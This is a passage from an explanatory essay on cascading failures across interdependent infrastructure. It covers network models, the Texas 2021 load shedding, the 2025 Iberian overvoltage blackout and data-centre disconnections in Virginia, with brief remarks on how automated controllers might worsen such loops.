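| Northern | 600 MW | 400 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Coastal | 600 MW | 400 MW | 667 MW | 0 |
| Southern | 500 MW | 200 MW | 333 MW | 1,000 MW |

The two lines left after the first failure could together carry 1,100 MW, which is more than the city needs. But the power doesn't divide according to spare capacity. It overloads the coastal line while the southern line still has spare capacity, and if the coastal line disconnects, the southern line has to carry twice its limit. The city then loses all its power, even if the lines run hundreds of kilometres apart.

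The same physics was visible at the Italian border before anything failed. At 03:00, UCTE recorded 3,610 MW flowing from Switzerland to Italy, against 3,068 MW scheduled, and 2,212 MW from France, against 2,650 MW scheduled. Some of the power sold across the French border was travelling through Switzerland.

A controller that monitors both remaining lines can relieve the overload by cutting 100 MW of the city's demand and the same amount of generation. The coastal line then carries 600 MW, which is its limit, and the southern line carries 300 MW. The city loses a tenth of its supply. But the controller needs measurements from the lines and a way to send commands, so this remedy depends on the kind of link that only spreads failures in Buldyrev's model.

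### The Polish grid simulations

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this changes the result, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers. The model's communication network was a copy of the grid with 10% of the links rearranged, because communication equipment usually follows the power lines, but not perfectly.

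Buldyrev's formula cannot apply directly to the grid, which has an average of about 2.42 links per node. If two random networks with that average depended on each other completely, the critical surviving share would be 2.4554/2.42, which is slightly more than 1, so they would collapse without any damage. Real grids avoid this partly because engineers do not connect substations at random.

In the main experiment, 5% of the nodes failed at random, and the researchers varied the share of grid nodes linked to the communication network. They repeated each case 1,000 times. One of the four variants used Buldyrev's rules, with no power flows. In the other three, power rerouted, overloaded lines disconnected, and once per simulated minute a control centre collected data from every node it could reach. It then calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloads.

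These three variants differed in what happened when equipment lost power or communication:

- Ideal: communication nodes always kept working.
- Intermediate: a communication node could fail when its grid node lost power. If the grid node had lost half its demand, the chance was 50%. The grid node then carried on without central control.
- Vulnerable: the same, except that a failed communication node immediately disconnected the generators and customers at its grid node.

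Under Buldyrev's rules, every increase in coupling weakened the system, so it was strongest with no links at all. In the ideal and intermediate variants, the system grew stronger with every increase and was strongest when every node was linked. The researchers measured strength by the chance that the grid would still serve at least half its original demand. More coupling weakened the power grid only in the vulnerable variant. An earlier version of the research, which also measured the average amount of demand served, found only a slight loss in that variant.

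The intermediate result matters most because the links helped even though they could fail during a blackout. Power failures could damage the communication network, but a communication failure only removed central control. It did not switch off working power equipment, so the damage could not spread directly back to the power network.

The benefit of coupling came from the control centre, which could act on distant overloads before the lines disconnected. Buldyrev's model has no such control function, so it could not have shown any benefit from coupling. In a separate test without a communication network, Korkali and colleagues found the Polish grid much more vulnerable under the power-flow model than under a simple contagion model, so adding realistic power flows did not by itself make the grid look safer.

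The simulations assume favourable conditions for the control centre, however. It has one objective, accurate measurements from the nodes it can reach, and commands that always work, and no one else is trying to correct the same overload. The simplified power-flow equations also leave out voltage and reactive power and become less accurate in very large cascades. The equations could not reproduce the voltage collapse and loss of synchronism that helped bring down the Italian grid. The results support linking a grid to a competent central controller, but they are much weaker evidence about several controllers with different owners.

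### When the link carries load

Links that carry power between grids raise a different problem because they can either share load or spread failure. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a model first used for sandpile avalanches. Grains of load fall at random on the nodes of two networks. When a node has as many grains as links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. A small fraction of the moving grains disappears so that load cannot build up forever.

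The researchers used two networks of 2,000 nodes each, with three internal links per node, and varied the chance that a node also had a link to the other network. As that chance rose from almost zero to about 7.5%, the frequency of cascades that toppled more than half of one network fell by about 70%. Beyond that point, these cascades became more frequent again.

A few links between networks help because the neighbouring network can absorb extra load, and most of that load never comes back. With many links, large cascades from the neighbour enter more easily, and load sent there can return. Each new link also lets the nodes at its ends hold more load before they topple, so the system contains more load that can feed a large cascade.

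As the researchers added links between the networks, the largest cascades across the combined system grew, even while each network on its own was becoming safer. The best number of links for one network was therefore different from the best number for both together. Most of the growth came from the capacity and load that the new links added. When the researchers converted internal links into links between the networks instead of adding new ones, the largest combined cascades barely changed.

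In an earlier paper, *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010), the same researchers had already concluded that an operator concerned only with its own network should add connections, while one trying to prevent large failures in both networks at once should remove them. So two operators could each make a sensible decision and together increase the risk that both systems fail.

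Two operators may disagree on how many links to build between their networks. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the lower-capacity network did best with a 5% chance of an external link and the higher-capacity one with about 30%. The lower-capacity network suffered larger incoming cascades on average, which could give both operators a reason to keep adding capacity. An operator that mainly wanted to avoid small outages would prefer no external links, but would then have more large outages.

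The researchers also tried the model on two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight connections between them. Increasing the connections from zero to eight and then to sixteen reduced the largest cascades in one grid, which fits the early part of the pattern. But the sandpile rules ignore the physics of power flow and move load only to neighbouring nodes, so the 7.5% figure is not a guide to how many lines a real operator should build.

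By contrast, the best choice in Korkali and colleagues' simulations was always either no links or all of them. The two results are compatible because the links do different jobs. Brummitt's links move load between similar networks, so the same link that relieves one network can overload it later. Korkali's links carry measurements and commands, and their effect depends mainly on whether losing them disables anything.

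### When a link between controllers helps

A link between two controllers probably helps if it lets one of them prevent a failure it could not otherwise detect, and if both can still do their basic job when the link breaks. It probably does harm if it adds little to what the controllers can do but losing it shuts down equipment that was working.

The water utility in the earlier example has a controller that runs its pumps when electricity is cheap. If the price signal disappears, the controller could go back to filling tanks when they run low. The utility would pay more for electricity, but customers would keep their water. If the controller instead stopped the pumps until the signal returned, a communication fault would cause a water shortage, and perhaps a shortage of cooling water at a power plant. Only the controller's default setting differs between the two cases, much as it did between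 the intermediate and vulnerable variants of the Polish grid.

The fallback also has to work under the conditions in which the link is likely to fail. A pump controller that fills its tanks at full speed whenever it loses the price signal could draw more power during a shortage. Its operator might miss this problem in a test that cut off the signal while the grid had enough power.

In all of these models, a link either works or fails, so they don't cover a link that keeps working but carries misleading information. An AI controller could receive a plausible but outdated figure for available power and act on it with no sign of a fault, so a fallback triggered by a lost connection would never start.

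The models also leave out cases where two controllers respond to the same problem. In the example with three power lines, cutting 100 MW of demand was enough to save the coastal line. If two operators both saw the overload and each cut 100 MW, the city would lose twice as much power as necessary. If each waited for the other to act, the coastal line would disconnect and the city would lose all its power. A link that only lets both operators see the overload does not determine which of them should respond.

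## Emergency actions that cut off another operator's supply

Load shedding can soon lead to a second shortage, as it did in the earlier example of the pumping station. The grid operator makes a cut that is right according to its own data, but the cut removes something that power stations need.

How bad this gets depends on how much generation each cut costs. Suppose every megawatt of cuts later removes g megawatts of generation. To cover an initial shortage D, the operator has to disconnect a total of

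S = D + gS, or S = D / (1 − g).

The loop gain, g, is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it travels round a feedback loop. If g is 0.1, a shortage of 1,000 MW leads to cuts of about 1,111 MW, and the operator might not notice the difference. If g is 0.5, the cuts reach 2,000 MW, twice the original shortage. If g is 1 or more, the cuts never eliminate the shortage. Grid operators influence g when they choose whom to disconnect, usually without knowing its value.

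### Texas, February 2021

The best-documented example is the Texas power crisis of February 2021, which involved human operators and fixed-rule equipment, not AI. The main account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, the US federal energy regulator.

Cold caused most of the initial damage. Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central United States had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts. Freezing directly caused 44% of them, and fuel problems, mostly a lack of natural gas, caused 31%. Many plants should have withstood the cold, since 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. Gas wells also froze, so gas supply was falling days before anyone disconnected a customer.

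The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, could import only about 1,220 MW from outside. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February it ordered local companies to disconnect 1,000 MW of customers. Power stations kept failing, and at 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. That started a nine-minute timer on relays protecting about 17,000 MW of generation, and the whole grid could have gone down if the timer had run out. ERCOT increased the cuts to 8,500 MW by 1:55, when the frequency rose back above the limit with less than five minutes left on the timer. FERC and NERC concluded that the operators had acted correctly.

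The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages.

ERCOT decided how much power to cut, and local transmission and distribution companies chose which circuits to disconnect. The companies kept registers of critical customers, such as hospitals, and tried to spare their circuits. Most of the gas production and processing sites that the investigators surveyed were not on those registers. ERCOT did not expect its orders to reduce the gas supply.

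Texas had a form that gas companies could use to request protection. But its wording excluded "field services", and FERC and NERC thought this could have deterred producers from applying. The state's gas regulator revised the form the following month.

Operators could sometimes make up for a missing entry with a phone call. In the neighbouring grid run by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), two transmission operators contacted gas companies during the storm and either spared their sites or confirmed that the sites had their own generators. Another operator, in an area with many oil and gas wells, cut power to some of them and heard no complaints, so it had no evidence of whether the cuts mattered.

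### How much the cuts fed back

At its lowest point, Texas gas production was 70% below its January average. FERC and NERC attribute 58% of the decline across the region to freezing and other weather effects, and 23.5% (21.5% elsewhere in the same report) to loss of power at gas facilities. Both power figures include sites that lost power because ice brought down a line and sites that operators cut off to shed load. The investigators call the contribution of load shedding unknown because the two kinds of outage happened at the same time and companies had not identified many of the gas sites.

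The timing suggests that load shedding had a limited effect on gas supply. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% already had them before load shedding began. Loss of power explained 18% of the decline in gas production in the 24 hours from the morning of 14 February, a period mostly before the cuts, and a similar share, 22%, on the worst day, 17 February.

Gas supply problems caused about 27% of generating outages. If those problems rose and fell in step with gas production, these numbers imply that loss of power at gas sites caused roughly 6% of the outages, and that load shedding caused only part of that 6%. The feedback probably deepened the emergency but was not its main cause. It may still have mattered, because ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 MW over the worst two days, and 6% of that is about 2,000 MW, twice the cut it first ordered.

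Gas companies also have emergency rules that let them cut off power stations. Pipelines are built mainly for customers with firm contracts, but many gas-fired power stations buy cheaper service that the supplier may interrupt. Only 29% of the gas-fired units with fuel-related outages had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* reports that in every major cold spell since that storm, local gas companies have cut off power stations without firm contracts to keep heating customers supplied. This makes sense for a gas company, but many gas furnaces need electricity to run, so some of the homes it protects could go cold anyway.

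The clearest case of one operator's emergency action cutting off another's supply involved power grids. On 16 February the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) lost an important transmission line. To protect its other lines, it cut about 4,300 MW of power flowing through its network to SPP. SPP, already short of power, disconnected 2,718 MW of customer demand and reduced its exports by 300 MW to ERCOT, which was also disconnecting customers. SPP reconnected everyone once its imports returned.

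Nothing in that episode fed back to MISO, so it was a chain rather than a loop. The previous day, MISO's operators had delayed a similar cut for about three hours because they knew both neighbours were in trouble. Another grid operator to the east helped by turning off some wind farms to reduce the load on the lines.

### Water, roads and chemicals

The gas shortage also disrupted the water supply through the power system. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. Across the state, authorities ordered more than 14 million people to boil their water, in cities including Austin, Houston and San Antonio. Burst pipes and power cuts both contributed, and the figure doesn't separate their effects.

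Road transport failed mainly because of ice, which kept trucks and repair crews away from gas wells. The wells bring up water along with the gas, and trucks collect the water from tanks at the site. When the tanks are full, the well shuts down automatically, so a missed collection could stop production at a well that had not frozen.

The effect on chemical and fuel supplies was slower. Output from petrochemical plants and refineries in February was half its January level, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas research cited by FERC and NERC. Water utilities buy disinfectants from chemical producers, and backup generators burn diesel from refineries, so the effects of a long power cut could feed back to the grid through shortages of these supplies. The drop in output does not by itself show that any water plant or generator ran short.

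### A load-shedding optimiser with one missing label

To see whether software would have chosen better circuits, suppose an optimiser must cut at least 100 MW while disconnecting as few customers as possible, and can switch only whole circuits. The figures are invented.

| Circuit | Demand | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 MW | 16,000 |
| East | 60 MW | 30,000 |
| South | 50 MW | 22,000 |
| West | 50 MW | 300 |

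If West serves only factories and warehouses, the best plan is to cut West and South. That removes exactly 100 MW, disconnects 22,300 customers and ends the shortage.

Now suppose one of West's 300 customers is a compressor that maintains pressure in a gas pipeline to a power station. The database lists it as an ordinary business, so the optimiser chooses the same plan. Gas pressure falls, the power station loses 60 MW of output, and the optimiser has to cut another 60 MW. It picks East, which brings the total disconnected to 52,300 customers. Cutting West removed 50 MW of demand but led to the loss of 60 MW of supply, a loop gain of 1.2 for that circuit.

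If the compressor were labelled as critical, the optimiser would cut North and East instead of West. This would disconnect 46,000 customers but cause no second shortage. Because the plan that fails initially disconnects only half as many customers, a test that counted disconnections over the first few minutes would favour the optimiser without the label.

The mistake is also more likely than chance. An optimiser that minimises the number of customers disconnected favours circuits with high demand and few meters, and a large electric compressor is a single meter with high demand. A separate switch for the compressor would help. If the compressor uses 10 MW and the utility can leave it on, the optimiser can cut the rest of West together with East, disconnecting 30,299 customers. Better optimisation alone would not help, because a stronger optimiser would select West even more reliably.

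A complete register also has a drawback, because each protected circuit leaves fewer to share the outage. ERCOT had to reserve circuits carrying at least 25% of its load for automatic load shedding, and local companies also had to spare critical customers. The companies struggled to rotate the outages when manual cuts reached 14% to 28% of peak demand, and some people went without power for as long as four days. Adding every gas site to the register would have made rotation even harder.

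### How buffers slow the loop

The compressor's pipeline would not lose pressure at once, because pipelines hold a lot of gas and operators add more before a storm. FERC and NERC give this stored gas as one reason why falling gas production did not always affect power stations immediately. Such a buffer delays the second shortage but does not change the loop gain.

The delay can be long when a loop runs through several sectors. Suppose load shedding disconnects a pumping station that supplies a power station with cooling water, and the power stays off. These figures are also invented:

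- The pumping station has a backup generator with fuel for 24 hours.
- Once the pumps stop, the power station's tank holds enough water for 12 hours.
- A fuel truck reaches the pumping station 30 hours after the power cut.

Without a delivery, the power station would run out of water at hour 36 (24 + 12). The truck arrives at hour 30, when the tank still holds six hours of water, so the loop does not close.

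But the fuel depot needs electricity to load its trucks. If the same load shedding disconnects the depot and delays the truck by ten hours, the fuel arrives at hour 40, four hours after the power station has shut down. The effects of the load shedding have then passed through logistics and water back to the grid, which loses a power station a day and a half after the decision to shed load. In general, this loop closes if the delivery takes longer than the generator's fuel and the tank's water last together.

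Even an on-time delivery may only postpone the problem. Suppose each truck brings enough fuel for 24 hours and the trucks arrive 30 hours apart. The pumps then stop for six hours in every cycle. If the pumps have no spare capacity to refill the tank, it is half full at the first delivery and empty at the second, at hour 60. The generator runs out of fuel again at hour 84 and, with the tank still empty, the power station stops immediately. ERCOT's load shedding lasted about 71 hours, so an emergency on this timescale is plausible, although most of its customers did not lose power for the whole period.

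Controllers can also use up a buffer in ordinary operation. The water controller from the earlier example saves money by filling its tank when electricity is cheap, so the tank might be only half full when the power goes off, even if the controller has broken none of its limits. The water would then run out at hour 30, just as the truck arrives, so the six-hour margin would be gone.

Slow loops are easy to miss in testing. A simulation that covered only the first 24 hours would end before anything went wrong. A controller that learns from experience would also have trouble learning to avoid the decision that caused the failure, because the penalty would arrive 36 hours later, after many other decisions.

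### What changed after Texas

Texas Senate Bill 3, passed in June 2021, ordered regulators and ERCOT to map the state's electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It also told regulators to write rules for registering gas sites as critical customers. Only sites that have prepared to operate in severe weather can qualify, so that exemptions aren't used on sites that would freeze anyway.

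A national standard now covers the same gap. In February 2024 FERC approved a rule requiring grid operators to prioritize identified critical gas sites when they shed load manually, as Power Magazine reports. The rule applies only to identified sites, so the unlabelled compressor in the example would still lose its power.

Information in the other direction has improved more slowly. In May 2026 FERC ordered interstate pipelines to publish how much gas they have scheduled for directly connected power stations, and to give the location of any problem in their emergency notices. Some already do this, but it becomes compulsory only on 1 January 2027. Freeze protection for gas facilities is still voluntary in most of North America.

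Gas sites can also agree to give up power. Demand response schemes pay customers to use less electricity during a shortage, and a gas site that joins one may end up reducing the fuel supply. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, the inquiry's preliminary findings, recommended barring critical gas sites from these schemes. ERCOT (2026) estimated that oil and gas operations reduced their demand by about 4,200 MW during a storm in January 2026. Some may have switched to their own generators, which would leave gas supply intact, while others may have stopped producing.

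Some power companies have added backup fuel instead. Oglethorpe Power's project at a gas-fired plant in Georgia included enough diesel storage to run four converted turbines at full output for about 70 hours, according to Power Magazine. That is almost as long as ERCOT's load shedding lasted.

Evidence from later storms on how well this works is mixed. The table uses Power Magazine's figures for the first three storms. Those figures cover different areas, so their outage totals are not directly comparable.

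| Winter storm | Peak generation outages | Load shed on operators' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW |
| Arctic storms, January 2025 | 71,022 MW | none |
| Fern, January 2026 | similar to January 2025 | none |

Gas facilities still lost power during Winter Storm Elliott. Eight of the 15 interstate pipelines that investigators asked reported a total of 53 power losses lasting almost 467 hours, according to Concentric Energy Advisors' *National reliability officials recommend study of additional natural gas infrastructure*. That count does not separate losses caused by load shedding from those caused by storm damage. BOE Report quoted FERC's chairman as responding that someone needed the authority to set and enforce reliability standards for gas.

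The evidence on the storms of January 2024 is thinner. FERC's *System Performance Review of the January 2024 Arctic Storms* (2024) relied on structured interviews with gas and electricity companies instead of the data collection of a full inquiry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticised this approach in *FERC and NERC Review of Winter Storm Gas Failures Lacks Transparency*. According to NERC, gas production declined only slightly in January 2025 while demand reached record levels.

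Winter Storm Fern was a harder test. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no energy emergency and no systemwide outages in Texas. Elsewhere, grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level, but ordered no load shedding. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive still called the storm a near miss. The weather was less cold than forecast, and school and business closures reduced demand. The gas system did much better than in earlier major storms, with production down about 13% at its lowest point.

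In September 2026 FERC attributed the improvement to better preparation, earlier recommendations and emergency orders from the US energy secretary. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, also points to power transfers between regions.

Most of this progress concerns equipment that keeps working in the cold. The critical-customer registers are much less proven. Operators ordered no load shedding in the storms of 2025 or 2026, so those storms did not test whether the new rules would keep gas sites connected during large cuts. Such cuts could be needed again soon. NERC has warned of pipeline and transmission constraints this winter in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

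## Equipment that protects itself and withdraws support from the system

In February 2021, relays in Texas nearly disconnected 17,000 MW of generation to protect turbines, which can be damaged by running too slowly. Disconnecting would have taken power from a grid that was already short of it, and the remaining generators would have slowed further.

Disconnecting is usually the safe choice for a single device. The owner of a solar plant loses some income while the plant is off, but a burnt-out transformer could keep it off for months. Disconnecting also seems harmless to everyone else, because one plant among thousands barely affects the grid. But when many plants are close to their limits and each is helping to keep the others within theirs, one disconnection can push others past their limits and make them disconnect too. Relay trips spread the North American blackout of 2003 in much this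 way.

Many generators absorb reactive power as well as supplying active power. If high voltage makes one of them disconnect, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage at neighbouring generators rises.

Suppose, using invented figures, that four solar plants each absorb 150 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive, a unit of reactive power), and that losing any one of them raises the voltage at the others by 3 kilovolts (kV). One of them, Plant A, disconnects first.

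| Plant | Rise in voltage that its relay tolerates | Rise from earlier disconnections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 kV | 3 kV | disconnects |
| C | 5 kV | 6 kV | disconnects |
| D | 8 kV | 9 kV | disconnects |

If plant B could tolerate 4 kV, it would stay connected and so would C and D. All four relays might comply with the rules in either case. The outcome depends on how the plants' margins compare, which no single owner can see.

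### The Iberian blackout, second by second

On 28 April 2025 a cascade of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power, some parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. Forty-nine experts from European grid operators and regulators wrote the official investigation report, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls this the first overvoltage blackout on the European system. The equipment involved followed fixed rules or human instructions, and the investigators do not attribute any of the events to AI.

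The main events took less than 90 seconds:

- 12:32:00 to 12:32:48: Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units by another 208 MW. Voltages began to rise quickly.
- 12:32:57: A transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW of wind and solar generation.
- 12:33:16: Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW.
- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 MW.
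- 12:33:19: Frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism, which means that their generators no longer turned in step with those in the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding started.
- 12:33:21: The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.
- 12:33:24: The direct-current link to France stopped. It had continued to export power from Spain until then, because operators had set it to carry a fixed amount.

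Only 22 seconds separated the Granada disconnection from the loss of synchronism, and 19 of them passed before the Badajoz plants disconnected.

### How the voltage got so high

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice oscillated for several minutes. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol for damping the oscillations. They switched on extra lines, reduced exports to France and put the direct-current link into its fixed-power mode. The oscillations died down, but the same measures raised the voltage.

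They did so because a transmission line both produces and consumes reactive power. Production depends on the line's voltage, while consumption grows with the square of the current. Halving the current cuts consumption to a quarter and leaves production almost unchanged, so a lightly loaded line can produce more reactive power than it consumes. Lower exports reduced the current in the lines, and each extra line that operators switched on added reactive power of its own.

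At 12:32, voltages on Spain's 400 kV network were still below 420 kV, within the permitted range. But operators had earlier disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage too low. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. To connect the rest, someone had to choose which reactors to use and switch them by hand. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

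Most large renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, that is about 0.2 MVAr per MW. When these plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 MVAr less, just when the grid needed them to absorb more.

The south of Spain depended heavily on those plants to absorb reactive power. Just before the rise, they were absorbing 2,300 MVAr there, compared with 1,300 MVAr for the connected reactors and only 74 MVAr for conventional power stations. Nearly two-thirds of the total absorption would therefore shrink if the plants produced less, and stop if they disconnected.

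Spanish rules required the renewable plants to use a fixed power factor, so they could not adjust to the voltage. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, noted that Spain had for many years required these plants to be capable of controlling voltage but had never used the capability. Conventional power stations did have to adjust to the voltage, but the rules set no required speed, and stations that fell short faced no financial penalty.

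### Why load shedding could not stop it

Automatic load shedding responds to low frequency, the usual sign of a power shortage. In Spain, high voltage caused the shortage, and disconnecting customers tends to make high voltage worse. The lines carry less current and so absorb less reactive power, and the disconnected equipment absorbs none. Some of the circuits that were cut contained rooftop solar panels, so disconnecting those circuits removed generation along with demand.

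ENTSO-E's panel found that the schemes in both countries had worked as designed, but they had been designed for a different emergency. More inertia from spinning mass would not have saved the grid either. It would have slowed the fall in frequency and given load shedding more time, but the panel's simulations still ended in a loss of synchronism. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes this finding against the popular explanation that Spain had too little inertia.

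### Did the parts follow their rules?

The Iberian blackout is an imperfect example of safe components combining into an unsafe system, because at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Some relays had voltage limits below the required level. Others acted instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Several conventional power stations also matched their reactive power targets in less than 75% of measurements, though the panel did not rule on whether that was a breach.

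When the transformer at Granada disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, about 4% above nominal and within even the stricter range that most of Europe uses. But the relay measured the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage higher relative to nominal. The relay was set to trip without delay at 10% above nominal. An operator watching the main network's voltage readings would have seen no warning.

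Other equipment and measures complied fully with the rules and still contributed to the blackout, including the plants on a fixed power factor, the measures against the oscillations and the load-shedding schemes. The rules left very little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the network and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An older plant could therefore disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded the permitted maximum and still comply. Near Badajoz, the last reading at one measuring point before the plants disconnected was 434.0 kV, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

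Nobody knows whether Spain would have kept its power if every relay had met the requirements. Some plant owners had no fault records, and the panel could not establish why most of the later disconnections happened. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) reproduces a passage explaining that the panel could not always determine their order either. These gaps make it harder to call the event a cascade, because plants that disconnect within a second of each other may be setting each other off, or may all be reacting to a voltage that was rising anyway.

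Albustami and Taha ran simulations that help with both questions. They adjusted one region of an artificial 2,000-node grid to resemble Spain before the blackout, with 26 renewable plants. The plants' relays followed published standards, except that a copy of the Granada plant could also disconnect without delay. They then reduced the plants' output by 708 MW over 48 seconds and watched whether the region separated from its neighbours.

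| Change to the simulated grid | Plants that disconnected before separation | Time of separation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 19.2 seconds |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | 0 | none within 100 seconds |
| Plants have no overvoltage relays | 0 | 84.2 seconds |
| A reactor replaces the absorption of each plant that disconnects | 6 | 55.1 seconds |
| Relays wait 0.05 seconds instead of up to 1 second | 26 | 16.5 seconds |

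In the unchanged run, the first plant to disconnect had an ordinary relay with a one-second delay, and 14 more plants disconnected within two seconds. Relays that meet a standard can therefore bring down a region's grid. The runs also suggest that earlier disconnections caused later ones, because replacing the lost absorption stopped the sequence after five plants, although one more disconnected later.

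Albustami and Taha deliberately built a fragile grid. The most exposed plant started only one percentage point below its voltage limit. In a less stressed version, at most four plants disconnected, no more than two of them because of earlier disconnections, and the region never separated. When the stressed version started with a margin of four percentage points, no plant disconnected while the voltage was rising, but a growing oscillation still split the grid after 82 seconds. The run without overvoltage relays looks better than it should because it doesn't account for the damage that relays prevent.

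I would put more weight on the second row of the table.

With the same relays and the same fall in output, plants that adjusted their reactive power to the voltage all stayed connected, and no owner had to accept a higher risk of damage.

### What Spain and Europe have changed

The panel's main recommendations follow from these weaknesses:

- Generators should control voltage wherever possible instead of running at a fixed power factor.
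- Grid operators should automate their shunt reactors and monitor in real time how much reactive capacity they have left.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, as other countries do.
- Grid operators should check relay settings, and investigate unexpected disconnections in normal operation before they contribute to something larger.
- Emergency plans should respond to fast changes in voltage, and load shedding should avoid circuits that are feeding solar power into the grid.

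Spain had started on the first of these before the panel reported. According to the power company Endesa, Spain's voltage control rules (operating procedure 7.4) kept renewable plants on a fixed power factor until June 2025. UKERC points out that the grid operator had identified the problem before the blackout and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

Putting the new rules into practice has taken longer. When Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, announced the first renewable plants authorised to control voltage, it had received 168 applications. Of these, 125 came from wind, solar and similar plants, and only 24 of those were ready to begin tests. Plants have a reason to apply because the operator gives participants priority when it decides which plants may generate.

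Red Eléctrica also planned to raise the share of measurements in which a plant must meet its voltage-control target to 90%, and temporarily restricted renewable output, pv magazine reported. *The (Hopefully) Enlightening Blackout in Spain* (Batlle, Barruso and colleagues, 2025) reports that parliament rejected a government proposal to strengthen the grid's resilience, even though the main electricity companies appeared to support it.

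At the European level, the panel described its recommendations as voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. This is a particular weakness for rooftop solar because grid operators can neither see nor control most small systems, so keeping them connected through a voltage spike depends on legal requirements for the equipment.

### Data centres that leave the grid

Customers' equipment can protect itself too. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a single transmission line. NERC's *Incident Review* found that utility equipment had not disconnected any of this demand.

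The fault was permanent, but the line's automatic equipment reconnected the line several times, as such equipment normally does, in case the fault had cleared. This caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and took the voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Many data centres count such dips. A typical scheme switches the site to backup power after three dips in a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

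Both sides had sensible reasons. Reconnecting a line restores power quickly when the cause was a passing one, such as lightning, and three dips in a minute may well be a sign of worse to come. Neither scheme took account of the other. NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres, so there was no ride-through requirement for them to break. (A ride-through requirement states how large a disturbance equipment must withstand, and for how long, before it may disconnect.)

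This event is a better example than the Iberian blackout of individually safe parts forming an unsafe whole, except that nothing collapsed. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power.

A larger event on 22 July 2026 came closer to a cascade. After another line fault in Virginia, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to leave the grid. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the two losses combined. PJM quickly reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

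The second wave was 37% as large as the first. In the terms used for load shedding in Texas, that is a loop gain of about 0.37, low enough for the disturbance to die out. The gain depends on how many data centres are still connected and how close they are to their limits. Both change as new sites open, so 0.37 is not a fixed property of the Virginia grid.

Engineers disagree about what went wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that the fault lay in uncoordinated protection schemes and in designs that companies had copied from site to site, not in any individual setting. The 2024 event supports Savalia's explanation, since most of the load disconnected because of the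 way two schemes interacted. Bernabeu's explanation fits the 2026 event better, because the first wave of load disconnected as soon as the line failed.

### New rules for large loads

NERC first responded in January 2025 by advising grid operators to ask large customers for models of how their equipment responds to disturbances, to study what would happen if all these customers disconnected at once, and to consider them when setting automatic reconnection. It also recommended limiting how fast their load may return, because a thousand megawatts coming back at once would itself disturb the grid.

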